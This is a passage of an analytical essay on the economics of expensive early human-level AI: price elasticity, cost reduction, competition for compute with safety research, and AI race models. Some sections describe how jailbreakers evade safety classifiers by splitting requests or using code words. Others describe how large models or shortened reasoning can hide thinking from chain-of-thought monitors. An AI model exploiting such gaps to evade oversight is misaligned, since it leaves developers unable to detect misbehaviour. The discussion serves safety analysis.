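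Copies of one model are also likely to share the same blind spots. Suppose ten studies each have a one in ten chance of missing a hidden flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If the same model produced all ten and they share a blind spot, the chance could be as high as one in ten. A developer that used its scarce copies to do a lot of safety research could become more confident than the evidence justified.

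### Who gets the scarce copies

Any copy that can do safety research can probably also do capability research or work on reducing its own running costs. Bowkis and colleagues explain why a company may find those other uses more attractive. A capability researcher can train a model, read its score and adjust the training, but nobody can directly measure whether a deployed model will one day act against its developer. Chen and colleagues, whose results are the most encouraging evidence for automated safety research, also expect that it may improve more slowly than capability research, because feedback on capability is easier to get.

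Safety staff would therefore have to compete for access. At $10,000 an hour, fifty researchers running one copy each for 40 hours a week would use $20 million of compute a week. They may not get it even if the developer promises it. OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by 2023 to work on aligning superintelligence, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a press report that it did not keep the promise. Safety staff are more likely to get access when a release depends on their results, because the people who want to sell the system then need them to finish.

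### Whether the findings carry over to a cheaper successor

The system most people eventually use will be cheaper than the one the researchers studied, and may be a different model. How much of their work still applies depends on how the developer cut the cost. Newer chips and better serving software run the same model, so nearly all of the work still applies. After quantisation, researchers would mainly need to repeat their tests. Training a model to reason more briefly changes how it behaves and leaves less written reasoning for a monitor to read. A distilled model may learn some of the larger model's behaviour from its answers, but a map of the larger model's internals would not describe the distilled model.

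Researchers usually have to apply results from weak systems to stronger ones. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that it is often hard to tell whether such results generalise, which is one reason to study the most capable system available. Applying results from that system to a cheaper successor of about equal ability should be easier, but there is little direct evidence. Chen and colleagues showed that their methods worked on larger models, but did not test them on smaller or distilled ones. They also did not test whether the improvements last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a developer might well use to shorten a model's reasoning.

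Methods probably carry over better than findings about one particular model. It took only about 2,400 training examples to improve the early version of Opus 4.8, so a developer could cheaply repeat that kind of training on a successor and test the result again. This works only for faults that someone already knows how to measure. Gan shows roughly how much less safety research helps when knowledge carries over only in part. In one variation, knowledge from the beginning loses half its protective value by the end, as models become more capable. Raising safety's share to a constant 14.5 per cent then lowers the total hazard by 29 per cent, compared with 37 per cent when all the knowledge lasts.

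The commercial reason for doing safety work early is also stronger if findings from the expensive system carry over to the cheaper model. Suppose the cheaper model is ready after 24 months and then needs nine months of safety work, so it reaches the market in month 33. If studying the expensive system first would cut those nine months to three, the developer would gain six months of mass sales and have a good reason to begin at once. If nothing carries over, early study would not bring the release forward, and a developer thinking only of sales would wait for the cheaper model.

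## What cost reduction earns, and what it takes from safety research

A developer reaches the cheaper model sooner if it works harder to cut costs, and how hard it works depends on how much it would earn from lower costs. Those earnings depend largely on how strongly customers respond to price, which also affects how many chips remain for safety research once the system is cheaper to run.

### How profit grows as cost falls

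Economists measure customers' response to price by its elasticity, e. If the price falls by 1 per cent, customers buy about e per cent more. When e is the same at every price, the quantity sold is

Q = A · p^(−e)

where p is the price and A reflects the size of the market. If a task costs c to run, the developer's profit is (p − c) · Q. For any e above 1, profit is highest at p = c · e / (e − 1), which is twice the cost at e = 2 and three times the cost at e = 1.5. The best price is therefore a fixed multiple of cost. When cost falls k-fold, the margin on each task also falls k-fold, but the developer sells k^e times as many tasks, so its profit grows by a factor of k^(e−1).

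| Elasticity | Profit after a twofold fall in cost | After a tenfold fall | After a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.07 times | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.5 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 2 | 2 times | 10 times | 100 times |

A lone seller facing a demand elasticity of 1 or less has no best price, because it could always increase its profit by charging more. Competition usually prevents this, since customers who find one model too expensive can switch to another. Their ability to switch also makes demand for one developer's models more elastic than demand for AI as a whole.

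### What customers did when prices fell

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, estimated the elasticity from sales on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. Several companies often host the same open-weight model at different prices, so the researchers could compare prices while holding the model constant. They found an elasticity of 1.08 to 1.11, at which even a tenfold fall in cost would raise profit by only about 30 per cent. But this estimate mostly reflects customers switching between hosts, sometimes because OpenRouter's software chose the cheaper one. The whole market's elasticity should be lower in the short run, but it could be higher over several years because firms take time to find uses for a cheaper model.

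A larger price change came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI offered the two cheaper models in its GPT-5.6 family, Terra and Luna, at half price through OpenRouter from 27 July to 14 August. On 30 July it also cut Luna's list price by roughly 80 per cent and Terra's by 20 per cent, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Together, the discounts came to 90 per cent on Luna and 60 per cent on Terra. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* reports that daily use rose 13.8-fold for Luna and 5.6-fold for Terra. At the full discounts, customers would have spent about 1.4 times as much as before on Luna and 2.2 times as much on Terra, which implies elasticities of about 1.1 and 1.9.

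Both figures are probably too high. The models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discount began, and their use was still growing when it ended. In the six days after the discount, at higher prices, customers used 1.38 times as many tokens a day as during it. Also, about three quarters of the share that Terra and Luna gained came from other developers' models. A customer who switches from another developer is worth as much to OpenAI as a new one, but adds nothing to the market as a whole.

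Ord described the same problem with higher prices when he told 80,000 Hours that more expensive tiers might not pay. If a developer charges ten times as much and keeps fewer than a tenth of its customers (an elasticity above 1), each higher tier earns less than the one below, and inference scaling does not bring in the money for more chips. If it keeps a fifth of them (an elasticity of about 0.7), each tier earns twice as much as the one below. So the developer has more to gain from bringing the price down if demand is too weak to support the expensive tiers, but it can do well by leaving the system expensive if enough customers stay.

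Demand could also be weak at every price, because many customers do not need the best model. Demirer and colleagues found that in December 2025 about 90% of usage went to models that scored about 0.6 or lower on an index of benchmark results, while the best available model scored above 0.7. The models used for translation averaged 0.32, and those used for programming averaged 0.51. Customers whose current model already translates well enough would gain little from cheaper human-level AI.

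### The jump at price parity

A constant elasticity of demand implies that sales rise smoothly as the price falls, but actual sales would jump when the price drops below the human wage. An employer that pays staff $100 an hour has little reason to replace them with a system that costs $110 an hour, unless it needs the work faster or cannot hire. At $90, it saves $10 an hour by switching.

Suppose people do 10 million hours of some job each month at $100 an hour. Cutting the system's running cost from $1,000 an hour to $110 would win the developer almost none of that work. If it then cut the cost to $50 and charged just under $100, it could make up to $500 million a month in profit once every employer had switched. Real employers would take years to switch, and wages differ between firms, so profit would rise more gradually than in this example.

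Most of the reward therefore comes at the end of the expensive period, but saving a month at any stage brings that reward a month closer. Finishing a month sooner is worth roughly one extra month of mass sales before rivals arrive. In this example, a safety project that delayed cost reduction by a month would cost the developer up to $500 million, far more than the project's chips and salaries.

A developer short of chips benefits well before parity. While it is turning customers away, halving the compute per task lets it serve twice as many at the same price, whatever the elasticity of demand. Once nobody is waiting, it has to lower the price to keep its chips busy, and a k-fold saving then multiplies revenue by k^(1−1/e), where e is the elasticity. A tenfold saving multiplies revenue by 3.2 at an elasticity of 2, and by 2.2 at 1.5. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with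 frontier efficiency* (2026) says that demand for models is "growing faster than capacity", and that the main aim of the company's inference work is to serve more tokens with the same hardware.

### A system that cuts its own running cost

A system too expensive for ordinary employers may still be worth using on its developer's own software. An hour of legal work is worth about the same to a law firm whether a person or the system does it, but an improvement to the serving software lowers the cost of every later request. If a developer spends $1 billion a month running its models, a 1 per cent saving is worth $10 million a month, enough to pay for 1,000 hours of a system that costs $10,000 an hour.

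A human engineer might find the same saving for $100 an hour, in which case the developer should use the engineer. The expensive system is worth its price when it finds savings that people would miss, or finds them sooner. In the example, finding the 1 per cent saving a month earlier is worth $10 million, so speed alone could justify many hours of the system's time, especially if good engineers are hard to hire.

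OpenAI has already used a model in this way, though the model, GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 family, was an ordinary commercial product. Sol analysed how requests were spread across the chips and suggested better ways to route them. It also rewrote kernels, the low-level programs that carry out the model's arithmetic. OpenAI says that this and related kernel work reduced the cost of serving by 20 per cent. Sol also ran hundreds of experiments on the small draft model that proposes its next tokens, which made text generation more than 15 per cent more efficient. If the kernel and draft-model gains multiply in full, they cut the cost by about 30 per cent. If prices fall tenfold a year, a fall of that size takes roughly two months.

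OpenAI reported these figures itself and does not compare them with what its engineers would have achieved without Sol. OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) says that Sol worked "within a human-led process". It also presents the price cuts for Luna and Terra as passing on the savings. A 30 per cent saving alone cannot explain an 80 per cent price cut, although OpenAI mentions other savings without giving their size. Axios points to pressure from cheaper Chinese models. Sol's list price stayed the same, so a developer's costs can fall well before its customers pay less.

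Anthropic has reported much larger gains on a task in which its models speed up training code, from about threefold in May 2025 to 52-fold in April 2026. These figures are self-reported too, and faster training code does not by itself make a finished model cheaper to run, though it would lower the cost of training a distilled one. The test code may also have much more room for improvement than serving software that engineers have tuned for years. Still, the trend is evidence that models are quickly getting better at this kind of work.

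Each saving also makes the next hour of the system's work cheaper. If the running cost halves, the same budget buys twice as many hours to look for further savings. The system finds the easy savings first, so this cycle could slow down as well as speed up.

### Competition for chips, people and the system's time

Distillation runs and kernel experiments use the same research compute as safety research. Gan reads one leading developer's 2026 accounts as showing that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. The pool of research compute is therefore large, and safety research competes for it with capability research as well as cost reduction.

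The two kinds of work also need some of the same people. An engineer who understands the serving software could make it faster or build tools that let safety researchers record a model's internal activity while it runs. Hiring more engineers takes months, and new hires need time to learn a system that few people have worked on.

Cost reduction is also a strong candidate for the system's own hours, because its results are as easy to measure as those of capability research. A program can check that a new kernel produces the same output as the old one in less time, and OpenAI built a tool to help check the kernels that Sol wrote. The developer can then calculate the saving in dollars. At $10,000 an hour, cost work would be much easier for a manager to defend than a search for hidden aims that may find nothing.

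### What safeguards cost to run

Safety measures can also add to the cost of every use. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports measured costs for two versions of a safeguard that reads requests and answers and blocks harmful ones, particularly those about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent. It also raised compute costs by 23.7 per cent and the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points.

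Attackers could still get through by splitting a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, or by having the model use code words in its answer. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that reads the request and the answer together. This more than halved the number of successful attacks but needed 50 per cent more compute, so the classifier now runs only on suspicious exchanges. A probe, a very simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, screens every exchange to find them. The probe adds almost no compute because the model has already done most of the computation.

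The new system adds about 1 per cent to compute costs, and during a month of use it refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the peer-reviewed paper on the method, reports a 40-fold reduction in compute costs compared with the classifier that reads both sides of every exchange. In 1,700 hours of attempted attacks, testers found one serious vulnerability but no universal jailbreak (a single method that works on many different requests).

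If the price of a system falls tenfold a year, a safeguard that adds 23.7 per cent to running cost delays price parity by a little over a month, and a later version that adds 1 per cent delays it by less than two days. A developer short of chips would sell about a fifth fewer tasks with the first version and 1 per cent fewer with the second. Developers therefore had a real commercial reason to leave the safeguard out at first, but have hardly any now. The engineers who reduced its running cost were doing both safety research and cost reduction.

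Not every safeguard will become this cheap. These classifiers detect a known kind of harmful content, and only a small part of ordinary traffic contains anything like it. A monitor that detects signs that a model is deceiving its developer may have to cover an entire long task. After distillation, the developer would also have to train a new probe for the new model's internals.

### Readable reasoning and cheaper models

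Another safeguard is a second model that can check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations of how well this works. In some of them, researchers change the problem, for instance by adding a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that the change affected the answer. Monitors that read the reasoning did much better than those that saw only actions and answers, and they did better when the model reasoned for longer.

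OpenAI then trained a family of models, the largest with about a hundred times the pre-training compute of the smallest, and ran each at several lengths of reasoning. A small model that reasoned for longer could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and its reasoning was easier to monitor. A likely explanation is that a large model does more computation for each token, so more of its thinking can happen without appearing in the text. But the small model used more inference compute in total. With that much compute, the large model could have reasoned for longer and performed slightly better, though its reasoning would have been less readable. OpenAI calls giving up this performance a "monitorability tax", and says that developers may have to accept it to deploy more capable models safely. It trained each model only once, and one of them did not fit the pattern well.

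Different ways of cutting costs could therefore have opposite effects on safety. Moving to a smaller model might make the reasoning easier to monitor, provided the model still reasons at length. Training a model to reason briefly could make it harder to monitor, since OpenAI lists limits on reasoning length among the pressures that could have this effect. Its two later reinforcement learning runs showed no significant loss of monitorability, but two runs are a small sample. OpenAI has since said that it trained GPT-5.6 to take "a more direct path" through a task. Neither of its posts on the model's efficiency discusses whether this made the reasoning harder to monitor.

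The small models in this study were not distilled from large ones, and distillation has its own risk. If a developer trains the smaller model mainly on correct solutions to hard problems, the training data will include few of the harmful requests that the larger model learned to refuse. The smaller model could match the larger one at mathematics and still be easier to misuse, unless the developer adds examples of refusals and tests for them. Quantisation carries a different risk, because rounding errors matter most where the model was already close to giving a different answer. The average score on a safety test may barely change while the model starts to answer some requests it used to refuse. A developer cannot rule out either problem by testing only the original model.

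### What cheaper inference gives back

Cheap inference greatly helps researchers look for rare failures. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 runs, they need about 30,000 runs. If each run takes six minutes, that is 3,000 hours of the system's time, which would cost $30 million at $10,000 an hour and $300,000 at $100 an hour. Anthropic's testers made 198,000 attempts to break the new classifiers. At one minute each, the same number of attempts on a system that costs $10,000 an hour would cost $33 million.

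Cheaper inference would also improve monitoring. OpenAI found that larger monitors generally did better, that reasoning monitors did better when they thought for longer, and that the extra thinking helped more when they could read the other model's reasoning. If inference cost a tenth as much, a developer could do ten times as much checking for the same money. OpenAI also got better results by asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had really used a hint, and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind the reply. A developer could save these questions for cases that already looked suspicious.

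This help comes late, because the large saving on tests arrives when the system is almost cheap enough to sell widely. By Gan's reasoning, safety knowledge prevents more harm the earlier researchers gain it. A lower price also lets more people look for ways to misuse the system. Researchers can avoid part of the delay by using cheap older models as monitors.

A system's mistakes cost its customers money, which gives the developer another reason to do some of this work. Suppose a firm pays $100 for a job and loses $1,000 each time the system gets it wrong. Reducing the error rate from 10 per cent to 5 saves the firm an average of $50 per job, as much as halving the price would. Customers already pay for things that benchmarks miss. Demirer and colleagues estimate that open-weight models cost 87 to 90 per cent less than closed models with the same benchmark scores, yet closed models handled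 most of the tokens on OpenRouter in 2025. They suggest that reputation, privacy, customer support or abilities that benchmarks do not measure could explain this.

Customers have reason to pay for fewer errors and fewer pointless refusals. They have much less reason to pay for research into whether the system would resist being shut down, since most of the harm from such resistance would fall on other people. So commercial demand supports the safety research that also improves the product, and the developer decides whether to do the rest.

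### When the two are rivals

More efficient inference could in principle free chips for other uses, including safety research. In Gan's reference case, customers use 45 per cent of the compute and safety research uses 5 per cent. If the developer halves the compute needed for each task and sells the same number of tasks, it frees 22.5 per cent of its compute, more than four times the share used for safety research.

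Whether those chips stay free depends on the elasticity. If the price also halves and the elasticity is 0.7, customers buy 1.6 times as many tasks, which leaves about 8 per cent of all the compute free. If the elasticity is 1.5, they buy 2.8 times as many and need 64 per cent of the compute instead of 45. Economists call the second outcome the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. The market-wide evidence from Demirer and colleagues points towards the first outcome in the short run. A single developer taking customers from its rivals is closer to the second outcome, and price parity would push it further in that direction.

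Cost reduction and safety research therefore conflict least when a developer has spare chips and the system would still cost much more than a human worker's wage after a price cut. Cheaper tests then help researchers, and the lower price attracts few new customers to compete for the chips. The two conflict most just before the system's cost matches the wage, when one more round of savings would open the mass market and every engineer and spare chip could help the developer get there sooner. A developer might also find that its cheapest remaining way to cut costs is to shorten the reasoning that its monitors read, and more chips would not resolve that conflict.

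## How close rivals change the choice

While only one developer has a human-level system, postponing cost reduction only delays its own sales. Once a rival has a similar system, the delay can let the rival open the mass market first. How long a developer can reasonably postpone cost reduction therefore depends on its lead, which is how long before its nearest rival it reaches a capability.

Recent leads have been short. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of about three months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Google took first place on that index from OpenAI in November 2025, when Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 against 151 for GPT-5.1. A year later, Anthropic and OpenAI sell their top models at the same list price. Benchmark comparisons cover only released models, so a developer could be further ahead with models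 it hasn't released. They also leave out running costs, and a rival may spend more to match a score.

### What a four-month lead buys

Suppose the leader needs 24 months of full cost work to reach price parity and has a lead of four months. As before, s is the share of that progress that comes from a developer's own work. If the leader moves all its cost effort to safety research for d months, outside progress continues and its own stops, so it reaches parity in month

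24 + s · d

The rival gets the same capability in month 4 and works only on costs. If outside progress helps both firms equally, the rival can use the cheaper chips and published methods from the first four months as soon as it gets the capability. It has missed only four months of its own work, so it reaches parity in month 24 + 4s. The leader stays ahead only if d is less than 4, whatever the value of s.

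The limit is longer if the rival has to start from the original price and gains nothing from the outside progress it missed, because it then reaches parity in month 28. With 60 per cent of progress coming from outside, s is 0.4 and each month of diversion delays the leader by only 0.4 months, so the leader can divert its effort for up to ten months. But four months is the more realistic limit, since anyone can buy newer chips and adopt published methods. The leader would also reach that limit by diverting half its cost effort for eight months.

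The calculation assumes that both firms cut costs at the same steady rate, that the rival spends nothing on safety, and that safety research has no effect on running costs. It also assumes that the rival learns nothing from the leader, and the result is sensitive to that assumption. If prices fall tenfold a year and the rival's system starts about 26 per cent cheaper than outside progress alone would make it, the leader has no time to spare. A rival that knows which methods worked could plausibly achieve that reduction.

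Even with no diversion, the leader's advantage shrinks over time. At s = 0.4, the leader reaches parity in month 24 and the rival in month 25.6, so a four-month lead in capability becomes a lead of about seven weeks in cost. A fifth month of diversion would put the leader 12 days behind. That delay would be a disaster for the company if the first to reach parity takes the whole market, but a minor loss if customers switch freely between suppliers. Economists and AI researchers have studied this kind of choice with race models, in which developers competing for a prize choose between speed and safety.

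### Lead, enmity and information

The best-known race model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report that became a journal article in 2016. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to the team's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster.

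When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader's choice depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by choosing less than s − Δ. Winning is worth at most s − Δ to the second team, while losing is worth (1 − e) · s, where e is enmity. It prefers to lose as long as s is no higher than Δ / e, so the leader chooses s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. With a lead of 0.5 and the same enmity, it chooses complete safety.

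When μ is 1, a team gains as much from giving up safety entirely as from moving from the lowest capability to the highest. The report's formulas then give the following chances of disaster.

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
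| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

More enmity between teams makes every case more dangerous, and here so does adding teams. Surprisingly, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. This is because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to make up for it, and a leader that knows a rival is close cuts safety to stay ahead.

Later work reached a different conclusion about information. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* compares the same three states of knowledge in a model where a disaster affects every competitor. According to the summary by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, it found that making capabilities public lowers the risk unless rivalry is intense and cutting corners almost guarantees victory. The value of secrecy therefore depends on the model, but there is less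 dispute about the value of a longer lead.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) uses enmity to represent how much a developer loses by coming second. It adds a rule under which the winner gives a share τ of its extreme profits to good causes. If firms regard those donations as e′ times as bad as a disaster, the rule multiplies enmity by (1 − τ) / (1 − τ · e′). When the winner gives away half the prize and e′ is 0.2, an enmity of 0.5 falls to 0.28. A leader with a lead of 0.2 would then choose safety of 0.72 instead of 0.4, because the difference between winning and losing is smaller, even though the technology is the same.

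### Dearer compute and more competitors

Jensen and colleagues ask whether expensive compute makes a race safer, which is close to Ord's hope for expensive inference. Each firm buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance, and the odds that it causes no disaster are

A · Xₛ^α · p^(−θ)

where Xₛ is its safety compute, p its performance and A a constant. The exponent α measures how well compute buys safety. A high θ means that better systems are much harder to make safe. Performance itself grows as compute to the power β.

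When the firms are identical, a higher compute price makes the outcome safer only if θ is greater than α / β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and a price cut leads firms to double both kinds of compute. At θ = 2, the odds of avoiding disaster fall by about 30 per cent, because the extra danger of a better system outweighs the extra safety work. At θ = 0.5, the odds rise by about 19 per cent. High prices therefore help when danger grows quickly with performance, and otherwise they mostly make safety work more expensive.

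The size of a firm's advantage matters too. Jensen and colleagues lowered the compute price for only one firm and solved numerically for both firms' choices. Unless θ was low, a small discount made disaster more likely. With a large enough discount, the other firm could hardly compete, and the favoured firm could buy so much compute that it could win and still be almost perfectly safe. Subsidising the firm that takes safety more seriously usually helped if the difference between the firms was large, but often made matters worse if it was small.

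Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, keep the industry's total resources fixed and change how many firms share them. With more firms, resources shift from safety to speed, because speed raises a firm's own chance of reaching AGI first. Above a critical market size, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. One likely reason is that a firm that drops out still faces the disaster a rival might cause. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it also makes disaster more likely depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size.

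### When firms can respond to each other

Real developers watch each other and adjust, and they earn money every month instead of competing for a single prize. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models both features. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold advances at a fixed speed g, slower than a racing firm. When the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk stays the same or grows as that firm moves further above the threshold. A firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a lower rate β with its rival's.

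In one pattern, both firms race forever. In another, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, two firms level at the threshold advance only as fast as safety does. If one firm is ahead, it stops at a distance it chooses and waits for safety or its rival to catch up. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium (a pattern that neither firm can gain by leaving). When the risk is high, only pacing is. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

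Two firms that are level at the threshold both do better by pacing when the effective risk of disaster from racing exceeds (1 − g) · (α − β), the extra profit growth that racing brings them. If α − β is 20 per cent a year and safety advances at half of full speed, the risk must exceed 10 per cent a year. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. But g is fixed, so the firms cannot speed up that progress themselves, and the model is about when to wait rather than how much safety research to do.

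Armstrong and colleagues found that secrecy can make a one-shot race safer, because a firm that knows about its rival's progress has more reason to cut corners. In a continuing race, secrecy has the opposite effect. A firm that can hide its progress until it releases a product can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, so it is more tempted to break from a shared slow pace. If firms can see each other's progress, each can respond when the other speeds up, and the fear of that response can hold both back.

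### One lab's restraint against a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) adds rivals to the earlier model of safety knowledge and hazard. Three labs each choose the share of compute that goes to capability research, with safety research fixed at 5 per cent. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three. Otherwise, one lab wins a prize, and each month a lab arrives ahead of a rival multiplies its odds against that rival by about 1.08. Gan compares the labs' choices with a common rule, a limit that binds every developer at once, set at the level best for the three labs jointly.

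| Case | Share of compute for capability research | Months to finish | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs, early arrival half as decisive | 8% | 29 | 49% |
| Three labs, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under the common rule, 0.25 points is enough, which just offsets the loss from getting the money later. The racing lab's threshold is 0.5 points higher because each lab counts only its own third of the danger that its speed creates, and another 7.5 points higher because a lab that waits alone gives up some of its chance of winning the prize. If all three labs wait together, their chances of winning don't change.

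This is why one lab achieves so little by slowing down alone. When one lab cuts its research to the level of the common rule, the other two slow only from 50 to 35 per cent. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent, but this improvement is only about a quarter of what the rule would bring if it bound every lab. More safety research does not remove the pressure either. When Gan raises every lab's safety share to 25 per cent, the labs respond by racing faster, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 per cent. Gan therefore does not expect the White House Accord of September 2026 to slow the race, since it audits safety but does not limit speed.

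The 18 months is an assumption, and Gan chose the prize's strength so that racing labs would spend half their compute on research. Only the 69 months is a result, and it depends on leaving out customers' payments during the race. Without those payments, a lab loses very little by cutting research almost to zero. If the common rule may delay the finish by no more than 12 months, the chance of catastrophe is 47 per cent instead of 6. If the starting danger is 25 per cent, the rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, a much smaller gain in absolute terms. Comparing one lab with all of them is more useful than any of these percentages.

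### An experiment with 338 players

In race models, players calculate their best move. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested what people do. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival technology companies. In each round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more than twice as much whatever the rival chose. After five rounds, each further round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, which was far more than the rounds paid.

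Unsafe choices gave the winner, but not the loser, a risk of losing everything. That risk was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe, multiplied by the group's maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. Players facing a 90 per cent maximum did not play more safely than those facing 60 per cent; both groups chose the unsafe option about 56 per cent of the time. A separate test of the players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. In the 10 per cent group, which the researchers added later, players chose the unsafe option 64 per cent of the time.

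They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest was imitation. If a player had just played safe, the odds of switching to unsafe in the next round were 1.8 to 1.9 times higher when the rival had just chosen unsafe. A 50 per cent chance, for example, would rise to about 65 per cent.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the title suggests. After a round in which both players had chosen safe, being one step further behind raised the odds of an unsafe choice by a factor of 1.34 in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048) and 1.27 in the other (p = 0.113). Only the first result is statistically significant at the usual 0.05 level, and barely. The estimates also imply that the effect reverses after a player's own unsafe choice, with players who were further ahead somewhat more likely to choose unsafe again. In a simpler analysis that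 averages over these situations, being ahead was associated with slightly more unsafe play, but not significantly.

The rules also give a player who is behind a reason to take risks. Only the winner can suffer a setback, so a player who gambles and still loses is no worse off for having gambled, but a developer that neglects safety and still falls behind might well do harm anyway. Since every participant had a rival, the experiment cannot show how much more safely people would act without one. It is reasonable evidence that people copy a rival's risk-taking, but only weak evidence that falling behind makes them reckless.

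### A race to a cheaper version

All of this work is about a race towards a new capability or technology. In an expensive period the leader already has the capability, and the finish line is price parity. Armstrong and colleagues' model is the easiest to adapt to this. If making the system fully safe would take 12 months of the leader's cost-reduction effort, a four-month lead is worth a third of full safety. A leader with an enmity of 1 would do a third of the safety work, or four months, which matches the limit in the earlier example. At an enmity of 0.5 it would do eight months, because the rival would rather come second to a fairly safe system than win with a dangerous one. At an enmity of a third or less, it would do all 12 months.

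The source of the danger matters more. In Gan's model, slowing down helps largely because it gives safety knowledge time to build up before labs train more capable systems. Gan also considers a case in which the danger comes only from having a system, whatever the pace of research, and stays constant except as safety knowledge reduces it. Slowing down then makes things worse because it adds months of exposure. The period when the system is expensive looks rather like this case, because cost reduction does not have to make the system more capable. Cutting costs slowly would bring little benefit unless the developer used the time for additional safety research. But Gan also assumes that the danger ends at the finish line, whereas price parity would multiply the number of copies in use and probably the danger as well. The developer therefore has a reason to finish the safety work by then.

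High compute prices also look less helpful in this setting. Jensen and colleagues found that they improve safety only where better performance makes safety much harder. That condition may well fail if better performance means a lower running cost, because running the same model on newer chips does not make it harder to control. Distillation or shorter reasoning might make it harder to control, for example if people could no longer read the model's reasoning. Where neither is used, a high running cost mainly makes tests more expensive.

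Perhaps the largest uncertainty is how much the first to reach parity would win. Jensen and colleagues assume that the winner gets everything. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race in which the second country also benefits as the technology spreads. It finds that countries tend to race when the advantage of being first exceeds the risk they see in going faster. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum similarly argue in a footnote that losing is much less frightening for states if the winner cannot dominate the others, who may then catch up. A company that reaches parity seven weeks late can cut its price and win customers back, unless they have signed long contracts or rebuilt their work around the first system.

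With Gan's mild prize for arriving early, the seven-week advantage in the example would raise the leader's chance of winning against one rival from 50 to 53 per cent. One more month of diversion would lower that chance by less than a percentage point, so it would not drop sharply at the four-month limit. But an equally mild prize is enough to keep Gan's three labs racing, and the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can race forever with no single prize. Labs can therefore be under pressure to hurry without a winner-takes-all prize, although the claim that a leader must never let a rival reach parity first does depend on one.

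Restraint by one firm has more effect in this example than in Gan's model, at least for a while. Gan's three labs start level, so the other two keep racing whatever one of them does. Here, the leader alone has the system for four months, and its decision determines how everyone uses it during that time. Once the rival has a system too, the leader loses that control, and a common rule would have to cover both firms' work on cutting costs to have the same effect.

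It might be hard to check that a rival was keeping to such a rule. Anyone can see a list price, but a firm can cut its costs without changing it, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6 Sol. Fudenberg and Koh's argument implies that hidden progress of this kind makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. Publishing it would help. Gan shows that if every lab published its capability findings at once, none could get ahead, and the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule. If developers shared their cost-cutting methods in the same way, most progress would come from outside any one firm. If only 10 per cent of a leader's progress depended on its own efforts, spending ten months on safety would delay parity by just one month. Sharing would also bring parity closer for everyone, and a developer that hopes to win on price has a reason to refuse.

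### A long lead or a mild rivalry

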